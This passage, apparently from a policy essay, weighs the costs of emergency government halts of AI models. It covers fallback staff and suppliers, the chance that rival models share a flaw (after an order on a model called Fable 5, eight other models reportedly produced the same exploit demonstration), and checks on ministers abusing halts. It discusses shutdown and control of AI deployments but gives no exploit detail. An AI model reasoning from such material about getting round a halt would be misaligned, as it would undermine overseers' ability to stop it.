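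Competition is a problem mainly for the expensive measures. The model's function is worth $365 million a year to each organisation, so a rival that saves $300,000 by skipping its preparations gains less than 0.1% of that value. But keeping 50 people who could otherwise leave, at $100,000 each, costs $5 million a year, and a firm that does this alone may well lose business. One answer is to impose the same duties on competing firms, as DORA does for banks throughout the European Union, though it doesn't bind a competitor that serves customers elsewhere.

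Two AI suppliers may also share a flaw. The second supplier in the table cuts the cost of a halt to $60 billion, but only if the holder can leave that supplier running. If both have to stop, the cost is $300 billion again. The expected cost stays below $104 billion only if the chance of a shared flaw is below about 18%. After the Fable 5 order, Anthropic found that all eight other models it tested could produce the same exploit demonstration, so a shared flaw is plausible. An older model from the same company might be even more likely to share the flaw. Trained staff and simple software wouldn't share it, which is a good reason to keep some of them even where a second AI model performs better.

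A halt that does less economic damage is also easier to abuse. Iran's domestic network made its long internet shutdowns more bearable, and an AI fallback could likewise make it easier for a government to cut off a company it dislikes. An emergency order could take effect at once but lapse after three days unless a court confirmed it, which would restrain a minister without delaying the halt. Published criteria for exemptions would make favouritism easier to see. But these safeguards depend on courts that are willing to overrule the government. Where courts are not, the economic damage a halt would do may be users' best protection.
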